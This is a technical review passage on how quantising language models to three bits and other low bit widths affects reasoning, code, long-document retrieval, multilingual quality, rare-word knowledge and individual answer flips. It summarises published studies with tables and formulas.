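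Scores alone don't show whether a quantised model misunderstands a problem or makes a mistake while working it out. Li, Su and colleagues (2025) examined the solutions step by step in *InfiJanice*, later retitled *Quantization Meets Reasoning*. They tested seven Llama and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights, quantised to four bits with AWQ and GPTQ and to eight bits with SmoothQuant, which rounds both weights and activations. They did not test GGUF builds or anything below four bits.

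Scores on GSM8K and MATH (a large set of competition problems) changed by less than two points at eight bits. At four bits, the loss depended heavily on the model's size. On MATH, Qwen2.5-7B fell from 72.5% to 69.8% with AWQ, and Qwen2.5-0.5B fell from 24.0% to 7.2% with GPTQ.

Li and colleagues then examined the problems that an original model had solved but its quantised version had failed. Five language models located the first wrong step in each solution and classified the mistake, and human annotators settled disagreements. About 60% of the original models' first errors were conceptual. The quantised models' new failures had larger shares of wrongly applied methods and faulty calculations than the original models' failures.

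This fits the idea that rounding mostly damages execution, but the comparison exaggerates the effect because the quantised model's new failures come only from problems the original could solve, while the original's failures come from problems it couldn't solve, where conceptual errors are likely. Logical errors also seemed to disappear after quantisation, which Li and colleagues attribute mostly to their method of recording only the first error. Quantised models made simple slips earlier, which hid any later logical errors.

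For the repair, they cut off each failed solution at its first wrong step and had a larger model finish it correctly. They then trained the quantised model to prefer the corrected version. They report that accuracy returned to the original model's level with as few as 332 examples and three to five minutes of training on one graphics card.

Focusing the training on the faulty step clearly helped. On MATH-500, a four-bit AWQ version of Llama-3.2-3B scored 36.8% after this training, compared with 27.8% when the preferred examples were the 16-bit original's own complete solutions. The published numbers are weaker evidence for full recovery. Four-bit Qwen2.5-3B scored 38.4% on MATH-500 after the repair, but 56% on the full MATH test before it, although the two tests are supposed to be equally difficult. A difference in test set-up probably explains the gap, but the size of the recovery is therefore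 uncertain.

### Loops and unfinished reasoning

A quantised model can also fail by never finishing. In *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models*, Alimaskina, Rudas and colleagues (2026) compared 16-bit Qwen3 models with two-bit GPTQ versions, allowing up to 32,000 tokens per answer:

| Model and test | 16-bit score | 2-bit score | 2-bit answers that finished reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, GSM8K | 95.8% | 93.3% | 99.8% |
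| Qwen3-32B, MATH-500 | 93.0% | 65.0% | 84.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 96.1% | 52.7% | 27.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 92.4% | 17.2% | 23.6% |

In many of the unfinished answers, the model got stuck in a loop, repeating the same 20-token sequence at least four times within about a thousand tokens. Sometimes it had not found an answer, but in other cases it had already written one, often the right one, and kept rechecking it until it ran out of tokens.

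Loops can cancel the gain in speed, because the time to an answer is the number of tokens multiplied by the time per token. The two-bit models generated each token 1.6 times (8B) to 3 times (32B) as fast as the originals. But in eight combinations of model and test where the reasoning had become unstable, the average length grew from about 1,800 tokens to 12,200, and the two-bit models took more than four times as long overall. A 4,000-token limit would have hidden most of this by cutting the loops short.

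Alimaskina and colleagues added a program that detects loops. If the looping model has already given an answer, the program stops it and returns that answer. Otherwise, it starts again with the 16-bit model. This raised Qwen3-8B's score on MATH-500 from 17.2% to 74.2%. Someone who chose a small build for lack of memory can't run the 16-bit model, so only the early stopping would help them. Sampling settings made a smaller difference. Raising the temperature, which controls the randomness of token selection, from 0 to 0.6 cut loops in the 32B model from 28.8% of answers to 18.0%, but didn't solve the problem in the 8B model.

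Alimaskina and colleagues tested two and four bits but not three, and they tested no GGUF builds, so their figures can't be used as results for a Q3_K_M build. Liu and colleagues found longer outputs only under aggressive quantisation, mainly in small models. In Marie's GGUF tests, the UD-IQ3_XXS build of Qwen3.8 27B wrote 30% more tokens than the four-bit build, but it should still finish sooner. If speed is inversely proportional to file size, the three-bit build generates tokens 1.6 times as fast and finishes 1.25 times as fast.

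### Code

Programs have little tolerance for small errors, since one wrong token can stop the code from running. Giagnorio, Mastropaolo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of Post-Training Quantization on Large Language Models*, ran a controlled test with AQLM, the method that fits tables of weight patterns to each tensor. They quantised two 7B programming models at several bit widths and had each attempt every problem 20 times. They also varied the sample text that guides the quantisation. These are the average success rates on HumanEval problems in Python and Java:

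| Model and language | 16-bit | 3-bit, general text | 3-bit, code and programming discussions | 3-bit, code only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama, Python | 29.8% | 24.3% | 28.2% | 27.0% |
| CodeLlama, Java | 32.2% | 26.5% | 28.4% | 28.0% |
| DeepSeek-Coder, Python | 45.8% | 41.1% | 43.7% | 42.5% |
| DeepSeek-Coder, Java | 41.4% | 37.7% | 39.1% | 38.7% |

When the sample text was general, mostly web pages, three-bit quantisation lowered scores by 4 to 6 points. Using the mixture of code and discussions instead recovered between a third and three-quarters of that loss. On McEval, a smaller test, the effect was erratic, ranging from a loss of 0.7 points to a gain of 8.3. At four bits and above, the choice of sample text rarely mattered.

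AQLM isn't a GGUF type, but Patodiya's importance matrices also gave better programming scores when they were made from code. A code-heavy calibration sample is therefore a reasonable choice for a three-bit model meant for programming.

The bit widths need care here too. AQLM stores each group of eight weights as several codes, so *M* codes of *B* bits take

$$\frac{M B}{8}\ \text{bits per weight}$$

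The "four-bit" setting uses two 15-bit codes, which comes to 3.75 bits per weight before counting the tables. It lost no significant accuracy in six of eight comparisons with the original models. The two exceptions were both CodeLlama writing Java, with losses of 1.5 points on HumanEval and 4 on McEval. A format roughly the size of a Q3_K_M build can evidently come close to the original on most code, at least with a method that trains its tables.

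llama.cpp's own types do as well on some models and tests but not on others. Zhao and colleagues also tested two versions of DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason at length before answering. At Q3_K_M, the earlier version scored the same on LiveCodeBench as its eight-bit baseline (36.2%), while the March 2025 version fell from 49.7% to 46.2%. On MBPP, the scores of their four models changed by between −2.2 and +0.8 points.

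Quantisation may reduce code quality more in less common programming languages. In *Evaluating Quantized Large Language Models for Code Generation on Low-Resource Language Benchmarks*, Nyamsuren (2024) tested GGUF builds of five 7B models on Lua. In *Quantize with Confidence?*, Afrin, Haque and Mastropaolo (2026) summarise the result as support for four bits as the practical compromise, with heavier losses in languages with little training data.

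Afrin and colleagues ran their own experiments on GGUF and five other formats, all at four bits. They looked beyond whether the code passed its tests and found that quantisation hardly affected security problems, but some formats made the code more complex or harder to maintain. No comparable study covers three bits.

### Long documents

Long prompts are difficult for a different reason, which is that the model has to find the relevant passage in everything it has read. Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues (2025), in *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?*, tested five Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models on prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. In the retrieval tests, the model had to report facts hidden in long passages.

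Eight-bit quantisation lowered scores by less than one point on average across all the tasks tested. At four bits, the average losses were 1.8 points with AWQ, 2.7 with GPTQ and 6.9 with BNB-nf4, a format from the bitsandbytes library. Retrieval scores fell most, and the loss grew with the length of the prompt, reaching an average of 23 points at 128,000 tokens with the worst method. The loss depended just as much on the model. On multilingual retrieval, BNB-nf4 lowered Llama 3.1 70B's score by 59 points but raised Qwen2.5 72B's by 0.6.

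They suggest that small errors in how the model encodes each token's position build up over a long text. Errors in the attention weights are another possibility, since a longer document contains more passages that the model could attend to by mistake. That would be a problem for Q3_K builds, because all three recipes store `attn_q` and `attn_k`, which determine where attention goes, at three bits. The informal Gemma report of exact retrieval with some attention layers left at 16 bits is consistent with this second explanation.

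Mekala and colleagues tested no GGUF builds and nothing below four bits, so the loss for a Q3_K_M build at 128,000 tokens is unknown. At that length, the 16-bit key-value cache for Llama-3.1-8B takes 16 GiB, about four times the size of the three-bit weights, so anyone who needs a three-bit build to save memory will probably have to quantise the cache as well.

### Languages other than English

Much of the concern about other languages goes back to *How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?* (Marchisio, Dash and colleagues, 2024), which tested Cohere's multilingual models at eight and four bits but did not use GGUF. Mathematics outside English was the weak point. Four-bit GPTQ lowered a 35B model's score on translated word problems from 49.8% to 43.3%, a relative loss of 13%, compared with about 2% in English.

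Their best-known result is for Japanese, where a 103B model at four bits lost 1.7% on automatic tests but 16.0% in human ratings. The two percentages measure different things, because the raters saw an answer from each version and chose the better one. Their 16.0% means that the quantised model won 42% of the comparisons instead of 50%. With 150 prompts, that is about two standard errors below an even split. On a set of easier prompts, Japanese raters slightly preferred the quantised model.

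The ratings still suggest that people notice damage that automatic tests miss, since the quantised model lost in all five languages on the harder prompts. French had the largest drop (16.6%) and Korean dropped less than English (4.6% against 7.4%), so the ratings don't show that a language's script determines the damage.

Mekala and colleagues' retrieval tests in 26 languages partly support the original concern. Four-bit methods lowered scores by 2.1 to 4.6 points in English but by up to 14 points in other widely used languages. Most of that 14-point drop comes from Llama 3.1 70B's collapse with BNB-nf4. The tests showed no consistent difference between Latin and other scripts.

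The evidence on three-bit GGUF models is more reassuring. Zhao and colleagues tested four models, and Q3_K_M lowered their scores by 0.5 to 0.9 points on two collections of Chinese exam questions. On MMLU, which is in English, the change ranged from no loss to a loss of 1.1 points. But Chinese is a major language for these models, so these results are weak evidence about languages such as Swahili or Norwegian.

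Borgersen and Goodwin tested their builds of Llama 3.3 70B, including Q3_K_S, in Norwegian. They concluded that quantisation doesn't disproportionately harm languages other than English, but their significance tests compared importance matrices in different languages, not the loss of quality in Norwegian with the loss in English. On multiple-choice questions, they forced the first token of each reply to be a valid option, which could hide a build's failure to follow the instructions. They used no human raters, and note that native speakers might have noticed less natural Norwegian that wouldn't show up in the scores.

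## Why some models and some knowledge suffer more

Three-bit rounding hardly affected a 32-billion-weight reasoning model in tests by Zhao and colleagues, but in Patodiya's tests it made a 3-billion-weight programming model useless, at least without an importance matrix. Larger models usually tolerate quantisation better, but size doesn't explain every case. Within a single model, quantisation also harms some words, facts and passages far more than others.

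### Model size and length of training

In *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs*, Ouyang, Ge and colleagues (2025) studied more than 1,500 quantised checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different stages of training). Most of the analysis uses Pythia, a family of research models with published checkpoints. The team took 20 checkpoints from each of six model sizes, ranging from 160 million to 12 billion weights, and quantised them to two, three and four bits with GPTQ. The last checkpoint of each size had been trained on about 206 billion tokens.

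For each checkpoint they measured how much quantisation increased the loss, which is the logarithm of the perplexity. This formula fits the Pythia results:

$$\Delta L = 0.017\,\frac{D^{0.5251}}{N^{0.2261}\,P^{5.4967}}$$

Here *D* is the number of training tokens, *N* the number of weights outside the embedding tensors and *P* the number of bits. A 0.2 increase in the loss corresponds to a 22% rise in perplexity.

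According to the formula, training the same model on twice as much text makes the damage from quantisation 44% larger, while doubling the model's size makes it 15% smaller. Doubling both makes the damage 23% larger. Going from four bits to three multiplies the damage by 4.9, close to the 4.6-fold increase in squared rounding error that the simple step-size formula gives.

Ouyang and colleagues suggest that this happens because the weights change a lot between checkpoints early in training, so the model has to work despite changes as large as those from rounding. Later, the weights barely move, and the model comes to depend on fine differences that rounding removes. The researchers base this explanation on plots of the weights, not on an experiment.

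Llama 2 and Llama 3 can be used to check the formula roughly. Meta trained the 7B Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens and the 8B Llama 3 on about 15 trillion, so the formula predicts about 2.8 times as much damage in Llama 3. In llama.cpp's tests, log-perplexity increased twice as much in Llama 3 as in Llama 2 at Q4_K_M, and 4.4 times as much at Q2_K. The prediction falls between these two ratios, although the models also differ in vocabulary and training data.

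The formula is much worse at predicting the amount of damage. Ouyang and colleagues estimate that three-bit quantisation raises a 7B model's perplexity by 22% once the model has trained on 0.3 trillion tokens. Q3_K_S raised the perplexity of Llama 3 8B by the same amount, but that model had trained on about 50 times as many tokens, and Q3_K_M raised it by only 8%. Part of the gap between forecast and measurement arises because Q3_K_S uses 3.64 bits per weight instead of exactly three. The team also fitted the formula's constants to Pythia models, and fitted new ones for Llama and Qwen. They forecast severe damage at three bits for models trained on 100 trillion tokens, but that is nearly 500 times the size of the Pythia data.

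The main cause may be the learning rate rather than the amount of text, according to Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*. The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the weights, and developers usually lower it as training goes on. A later checkpoint therefore comes with both more training text and a lower learning rate, so comparing checkpoints from one run can't separate the two effects.

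SmolLM3, a 3B model, helps to separate the effect of longer training from the effect of lowering the learning rate, because its developers kept the learning rate constant for about 10 trillion tokens. The damage from four-bit quantisation rose early in training, then stayed fairly level, and jumped when the learning rate began to fall.

Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues then trained their own models of 160 million weights on between 10 and 100 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate only at the end of each run. Quantising the finished models to four bits damaged them all by a similar amount. This is better evidence about causes than a formula fitted to existing checkpoints, but the models were tiny. In a similar test with 70 million weights, the damage did grow slowly with more training text, so the length of training may matter somewhat.

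Later training stages also affect how robust a model is to three-bit rounding. SmolLM3 became more robust after training on long documents, much less robust after training on reasoning, and more robust again during instruction tuning. Averaging the weights of several checkpoints also helped. The size and token count on a model card are therefore a weak guide to how much quality a model will lose at three bits.

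Other studies also find that larger models lose less quality when quantised. *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models* (2026) gives two reasons: rounding introduces less error in each layer of a larger model, and the later layers amplify that error less. The pattern also appears in GGUF builds. In tests by Song and colleagues (2025), which Singh and colleagues cite, a 14B model scored 89% on GSM8K at both Q5_K and Q3_K, while a 1.5B model's score fell from 59.1% at Q5_K to 46.5% at Q3_K.

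### Words a model can use but not define

Singh and colleagues tested how quantisation affects models' knowledge of 429 rare English words, such as "pusillanimous" and "recondite". A typical word on the list occurs about once in 4.6 million words of ordinary text. The test covered 27 models with 0.35 billion to 14 billion weights, in 216 GGUF files from Ollama and Unsloth.

Each model had to write sentences that included the word and, separately, define it in one sentence. The sentences counted as a success if the word appeared in them, even if the model misused it. A program checked the definitions against lists of synonyms. Two language models then graded all the definitions without being told which build had written them, and their grades showed losses of about the same size.

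Qwen2.5-3B shows the problem most clearly at three bits. Its Q3_K_M build included the word 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the original, but its share of correct definitions fell from 89% to 47%. The build still wrote fluent English, so a user might not notice the errors.

Of the 51 three-bit files, 22 defined significantly fewer words than their originals. Most of these lost 4% to 8% of their definitions, but LFM2.5-1.2B lost 22% at Q3_K_S and Granite-4.0-H-350M lost 60%. Q3_K_S builds made up 12 of the 22. Singh and colleagues could compare Q3_K_S with a larger recipe for 13 models that had a damaged three-bit file. Q3_K_S did worse in 11 of them, as expected from the recipes.

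The table gives the shares of words that a selection of models used and defined:

| Build | Used, original | Used, build | Defined, original | Defined, build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-4.0-H-350M, Q3_K_M | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Q3_K_M | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.47 |
| Granite-4.0-H-1B, Q2_K | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Q2_K | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.29 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, Q2_K | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.94 | 0.02 |
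| Llama-3.2-3B, Q2_K | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Q2_K | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.87 |

The Qwen2.5-3B result comes only from Ollama's build. An importance matrix repaired several builds of the programming version of this model, so a different Q3_K_M build might keep more of the model's definitions. The source of the build mattered for Llama-3.2-1B, which lost 61% of its definitions in Ollama's Q2_K build and 44% in Unsloth's.

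At two bits, Qwen2.5-3B, Phi-3 and Phi-3.5-mini lost almost everything. Models below 2 billion weights lost 20% to 67% of their definitions, though most of them kept using the words. For example, the Q2_K build of Granite-4.0-H-1B answered that "dirge" was not an official English word, but also wrote "We decided to take a dirge through Europe". The other models with about 3 billion weights or more lost at most 14%, except Phi-4-mini, which lost 43%.

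Defining a word is harder than repeating one from the prompt, so some gap between the two tests would be unsurprising. To test whether rarity also matters, Singh and colleagues asked 11 of the models to define 100 common words. At Q3_K_M, Granite-4.0-H-350M lost 47% of its rare-word definitions but only 3% of its common-word ones. Six of the eight models below 2 billion weights lost significantly more of the rare words, and none showed the reverse.

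The number of weights in a model predicted its losses much better than the size of its vocabulary did. Excluding the three broken models, the share of definitions that survived two-bit quantisation had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the number of weights and 0.12 with the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The larger model also did better in five of the six families with several sizes. These correlations don't show that size caused the difference, because the developers may have used different training data for each size.

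Results from two mixture-of-experts models suggest that the number of weights a model stores matters more than the number it uses for each token. LFM2-8B-A1B uses about 1.5 billion of its 8.3 billion weights for each token, but it lost only 9% of its definitions at Q2_K, while the ordinary models with 1 to 1.5 billion weights lost at least 30%. Granite's mixture-of-experts model, with 7 billion weights, lost none, although it was measured against an 8-bit file.

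Perplexity is useful for identifying which builds have lost more definitions, but similar percentage increases can accompany very different losses. Across the nine sets of builds with perplexity measurements, the rank correlation between perplexity increase and definition loss at two bits was 0.96. Yet at Q2_K, perplexity rose by 44.7% in Qwen2.5-7B and 47.6% in Granite-4.0-H-1B, while Qwen2.5-7B lost 3.6% of its definitions and Granite-4.0-H-1B lost 43.6%.

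### Popular facts can suffer more

Singh and colleagues suggest that a model stores the meanings of rare words less redundantly because it saw those words less often in training. They didn't examine the weights, and research on factual questions suggests the opposite.

Singh and colleagues report results from Wu and colleagues (2026), who tested eleven compression methods on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. The models lost a larger share of their original accuracy on questions about popular subjects, measured by Wikipedia page views, than on questions about obscure ones. *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also reports milder damage to rare examples at three and four bits, both in web text and in PopQA, a set of 14,000 factual questions with popularity ratings.

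Model size could explain much of the conflict. In the rare-word study, no model with 7 billion or more weights lost more than 9% of its definitions, even at two bits, so there was little damage that rarity could explain. How often people use a word also differs from how often they look up a person or a place.

The method of counting also matters, because if the original model already gets most obscure questions wrong, few of its answers can change from right to wrong. In one analysis, Singh and colleagues allowed for this by counting only words that the original had defined correctly. Qwen2.5-1.5B then lost 80% of the rarest third of the words at Q2_K and 53% of the least rare third. This problem doesn't explain Wu and colleagues' result, because they measured the loss relative to the original's accuracy. The claim that models lose rare knowledge first is best supported for word meanings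 in models below about 2 billion weights.

### Different methods fail on the same texts

Whether quantisation makes a model worse at predicting a passage depends more on the original model than on the quantisation method. Chang and colleagues measured the increase in loss on 10,000 English web documents, each cut to 512 tokens. They tested four models with 7 to 70 billion weights, quantised to three and four bits with methods including GPTQ and AWQ.

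Across 50 pairs of quantised models, the average correlation between the two sets of losses was 0.82. A document in the worst-affected tenth under one method had about a two-in-three chance of being in the worst tenth under another, compared with one in ten if the methods failed independently. GGUF types weren't tested, but Q3_K and IQ3 builds probably do badly on many of the same documents.

*SPEAR* (2026) reports similarly uneven damage at four bits in three Llama models. It compares the internal states of the original and quantised models on nine texts, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two states point in the same direction. The worst text scored more than 0.2 below the best at 25% to 66% of token positions, depending on the model and method.

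Chang and colleagues could partly predict the losses from the original model alone. As a model processes a token, each block adds its results to the values in a list of numbers called the residual stream. Documents for which these numbers were small in the last layer tended to suffer more at three bits. The average correlations between the size of the numbers and the loss were between −0.66 and −0.80 in the four models.

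This is surprising, because large activations usually magnify errors in the weights. The explanation seems to lie in a rescaling step called RMSNorm, which comes just before the feed-forward tensors:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(z)_i=\gamma_i\,\frac{z_i}{\sqrt{\frac1d\sum_{j=1}^{d} z_j^2}}$$

Here *z* is the list of *d* numbers in the residual stream, and γ is a list of multipliers learned in training. In the upper layers, the multipliers are often smallest where the largest outliers occur.

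Suppose the list has only four numbers and the multipliers are 0.1, 1, 1 and 1. RMSNorm turns the list 10, 1, 1, 1 into four values of about 0.20. It turns the smaller list 2, 1, 1, 1 into 0.15, 0.76, 0.76 and 0.76. Measured by the square root of the sum of squares, the list that started smaller ends up more than three times as large as the other, so it will magnify rounding errors in the next tensors more.

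The evidence for this chain is correlational. In most upper layers, larger inputs after RMSNorm coincided with larger errors in the feed-forward output, but Chang and colleagues didn't vary the size of the residual stream to test whether the damage changed with it.

They intervened on the quantised model to find where the errors arise. Predictions on documents with large losses depended heavily on the later layers, but restoring those layers' weights to 16 bits barely lowered perplexity because the activations reaching them already contained errors from earlier layers. Replacing the output of the `ffn_gate` tensors with the original model's values lowered perplexity substantially.

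All three Q3_K recipes store `ffn_gate` at three bits, so it could be a candidate for extra bits. The experiment doesn't show how much a more precise `ffn_gate` would help by itself, because the replacement values also remove errors that came from earlier tensors.

### Noise and collapse

Rounding can make a model's calculations less precise, or it can stop them from working altogether. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* that these are different kinds of failure. They used GPTQ to quantise Llama-3.1-8B and three models of similar size, then tested them mainly on prompts such as "The capital of France is".

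When the four-bit Llama model got a fact wrong that the original knew, the right answer usually still ranked among its most likely tokens. At two bits, the right answer fell to a rank in the thousands, and accuracy dropped to zero. The interventions are stronger evidence for two kinds of failure, because these measurements alone could mean that two-bit quantisation does the same thing as four-bit, only more severely.

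In one experiment, Zhou and colleagues ran the quantised model but replaced its internal state at the last token of the subject ("France" in the example) with the original model's state. At four bits, doing this in the early layers greatly raised the probability of the right answer. At two bits it had almost no effect, because the later layers couldn't use the correct information.

They also tried to repair the models without training. Keeping the first two layers of Llama-3.1-8B at eight bits recovered 68% of the facts that four-bit quantisation had lost. Amplifying the output of the layer with the most confident prediction raised this to 75%. Similar repairs failed at two bits, where the damage began in the early layers. Rounding only the first two layers to two bits, with the rest at 16 bits, cut accuracy from 100% to 42% on facts that the four-bit model had kept.

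Zhou and colleagues didn't repeat these interventions at three bits. Their internal measurements of three-bit models resemble those of four-bit models. In both, attention stays close to the original model's, and the right answer still gains probability in the later layers. Yet GSM8K accuracy fell from 56.8% in the original to 51.3% at four bits and 10.2% at three, so accumulated noise can evidently ruin a long calculation even when there is no collapse.

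A Q3_K build should do much better than that, because each of its scales covers far fewer weights than a scale in this GPTQ format. Kurt's Q3_K_S build of the instruction-tuned version lost only 12% of the GSM8K score.

Whether a model collapses depends on more than bit width. Ollama's Q2_K build of Qwen2.5-3B produced only digits and fragments of text, and its perplexity was 21,797, compared with 9 for the original. The Q2_K build of Qwen2.5-7B kept nearly all its definitions. An importance matrix also fixed similar broken builds without adding bits, so the values that weights are rounded to can determine whether a model collapses.

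The same study gives some support to Chang and colleagues' finding about shared failures. Zhou and colleagues took the facts that Llama-3.1-8B had lost under four-bit GPTQ and tested a four-bit AWQ version of the model on them, which got only 28% right.

### Which tensors are most sensitive

To compare types of tensor, Zhou and colleagues rounded one type at a time to four bits and left the rest of the model at 16. They used the facts that the original knew and the fully four-bit model got wrong. The table gives the percentage of these facts that each model still got right, so a low figure means a sensitive tensor:

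| Rounded tensors | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `attn_q` and `attn_k` | 89.7 | 89.9 | 71.0 | 76.1 |
| `attn_output` | 88.6 | 89.7 | 78.9 | 81.8 |
| `ffn_gate` and `ffn_up` | 70.7 | 86.6 | 63.6 | 50.7 |
| `attn_v` | 54.4 | 65.7 | 69.0 | 61.1 |
| `ffn_down` | 49.6 | 45.8 | 64.2 | 70.0 |

In Llama and Mistral, quantising `attn_v` and `ffn_down` did the most harm. This supports the Q3_K_M recipe, which gives both of them extra bits. Q3_K_M also gives extra bits to `attn_output`, but the case for that is much weaker.

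The Q3_K_M recipe may suit other models less well. In Gemma, rounding `ffn_gate` and `ffn_up` did the most harm, and Q3_K_M leaves both at three bits. Llama and Mistral were also most sensitive in their first few layers, where Q3_K_M uses extra bits. In Qwen3 and Gemma, the damage instead built up evenly across the layers.

In *The Illusion of Equivalency*, Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026) reach a nearly opposite conclusion, that `attn_q` and `attn_k` are the most sensitive. They made llama.cpp builds of four models with 3 to 8 billion weights and compared the distribution of the attention weights before and after quantisation. At Q3_K, the KL divergence exceeded 5 for `attn_q` and `attn_k` but was close to zero for `attn_v` and `attn_output`.

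The quantisation recipe itself could produce this result. In llama.cpp, Q3_K is an alias for Q3_K_M, which stores `attn_q` and `attn_k` at three bits and the other two attention tensors at four or five bits. Rababah and colleagues don't report which type was used for each tensor.

The divergence between weight distributions doesn't track the loss of quality very well either. For `attn_q` and `attn_k`, it was only about 0.75 at Q2_K, although Q2_K raised perplexity much more than Q3_K in all four models. Two sets of weights can have similar distributions even if many individual weights have changed, and the reverse is also possible.

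Unlike Rababah and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues rounded the tensors separately and tested the resulting models. Their results are therefore the better guide to where extra bits would help, at least for short factual questions. In long documents, `attn_q` and `attn_k` may matter more.

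## Individual answers, truthfulness and social bias

Accuracy is an average, so it can stay level while many individual answers change. Suppose a tester puts the same 1,000 questions to an original model and to a three-bit build of it:

| | Build right | Build wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original right | 690 | 60 |
| Original wrong | 50 | 200 |

The original model answers 750 of 1,000 questions correctly and the quantised build answers 740, so accuracy falls by one percentage point. But 110 answers, or 11%, change from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

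### Worse, or only different

McNemar's test, the standard test for paired results like these, uses only the 110 flips. If the build is no worse overall, each flip is as likely to be a gain as a loss. With *b* losses and *c* gains, the test statistic is

$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

By chance alone, this statistic exceeds 3.84 about one time in 20. Here it is 100/110, or 0.91 (*p* = 0.34), so the build may be no worse than the original. A split of 66 losses to 44 gains would give 4.4 (*p* = 0.04). The same one-point drop would also be convincing if it came from 11 losses and one gain, because chance would rarely produce such a lopsided split.

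A high *p*-value doesn't mean the build behaves like the original, since 110 answers still changed. Dutta, Krishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, made this point early. They separate measures of capability, such as accuracy and perplexity, from measures of distance from the original, such as flips and KL divergence. Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, write that in the earlier results accuracy fell by less than 2% while 5% to 16% of answers flipped.

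GGUF builds show the same pattern. For *Accuracy is Not Enough*, Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues (2026) made llama.cpp builds of five models with 1 to 8 billion weights. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, a Q4_0 build of Teuken-7B scored 68.7%, compared with 68.9% for the original, yet 89 of its 1,838 answers (4.84%) had flipped. The team tested Q2_K and four types with four or more bits, but no Q3_K or IQ3 build.

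Even eight-bit quantisation changes some answers. *Chinese Decision* (2026) compares three small models with their Q8_0 builds on 307,900 decisions each. Accuracy moved by at most 0.018 points, while between 948 and 1,240 answers changed in each direction. The Q8_0 builds' top choices differed from the originals' about 1% of the time. Merging a fine-tuning add-on into the 16-bit weights, without quantisation, changed about half a percent of top choices, so a few changed answers are normal after any small numerical change.

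### Margins

A model's margin on a question is the gap between its two leading options, measured in logarithms:

$$m = \ln p_1 - \ln p_2$$

Suppose the original model gives A a probability of 0.80 and B 0.10 on one question, and 0.45 and 0.40 on another. The margins, the natural log of A's probability divided by B's, are 2.08 and 0.12. If rounding lowers both margins by 0.30, the first becomes 1.78 and the answer stays A. The second becomes −0.18, so B is now about 1.2 times as probable as A and the model's answer changes to B.

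Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (2026) propose in *Which Decisions Low-Bit Quantization Breaks, and How to Predict Them* that quantisation shrinks margins roughly in proportion. As *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) summarises their result, the margin after quantisation is approximately

$$m' \approx c\,m + b$$

with *c* usually below one, and this line predicts the flip rates of 16 language models. Shrinkage can't flip an answer by itself, because multiplying a positive margin by a positive number leaves it positive. It brings more questions within reach of the offset *b* and of the random scatter around the line.

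*Sirius-Tiamat* repeats the analysis on a model with 421 million weights that picks from a fixed list of options in a single pass. This isn't a chat model or a GGUF build, but the test does reach three bits:

| Bits | Slope *c* | Offset *b* | Scatter (standard deviation) | Decisions flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.00 | −0.02 | 0.14 | 0.5% |
| 6 | 0.99 | +0.04 | 0.43 | 1.5% |
| 5 | 1.01 | −0.10 | 0.74 | 2.9% |
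| 4 | 1.01 | −0.43 | 1.30 | 5.4% |
| 3 | 0.95 | −1.23 | 2.47 | 15.3% |

Here the slope barely changes, but margins shift downwards, and the scatter nearly doubles between four bits and three. The original model's margin also predicts less reliably which answers will flip. When a flipped answer was compared with an unflipped one, the flipped answer had the smaller original margin 91% of the time at four bits and 78% at three.

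The downward shift may partly come from how the study measures margins. It compares the original model's first choice with whichever other option scores best after rounding. With several competitors, random noise will usually lift at least one of them, so the measured margin falls even if rounding favours no option. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Almeida Felicio, 2026) compared the same two leading tokens before and after compression and found that close margins moved down about as often as up.

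The number of flips also depends on the questions. In the single-pass model, 4% of the questions resembling its training data had margins below one, compared with 59% of those from public benchmarks. The flip rate on one set of questions is therefore a poor predictor of the rate on another.

Quantisation is most likely to flip answers that the original model only narrowly preferred, so different builds may well flip many of the same ones. Chang and colleagues found a similar overlap between different three- and four-bit methods, which degraded the model most on many of the same documents. Agreement between two quantised builds is therefore weak evidence that either matches the original.

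### From divergence to flips

Almeida Felicio also looked for a way to convert published divergence figures into flips of the most likely next token. The study covers 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models, including simple rounding at three to eight bits, but no GGUF builds. The best guide was total variation, the amount of probability that has moved from some tokens to others:

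$$\mathrm{TV} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i |P_i - Q_i|$$

If the probabilities of three tokens change from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the total variation is 0.2. The share of flipped tokens in a text was typically 1.05 times the average total variation over that text.

KL divergence is harder to convert into a flip rate. A small disturbance changes the margins in proportion to its size but the divergence in proportion to its square, so flips should grow roughly as the square root of the divergence. The ratio of flips to that square root varied fourfold between combinations of model and text. The square-root relationship is also only approximate for three-bit GGUF files. In the WikiText-2 benchmark of Qwen3.6 27B, Unsloth's Q3_K_M build had 1.8 times the divergence of its Q4_K_M build, which implies about a third more flipped tokens, but it had about two-thirds more (9.6% against 5.8%).

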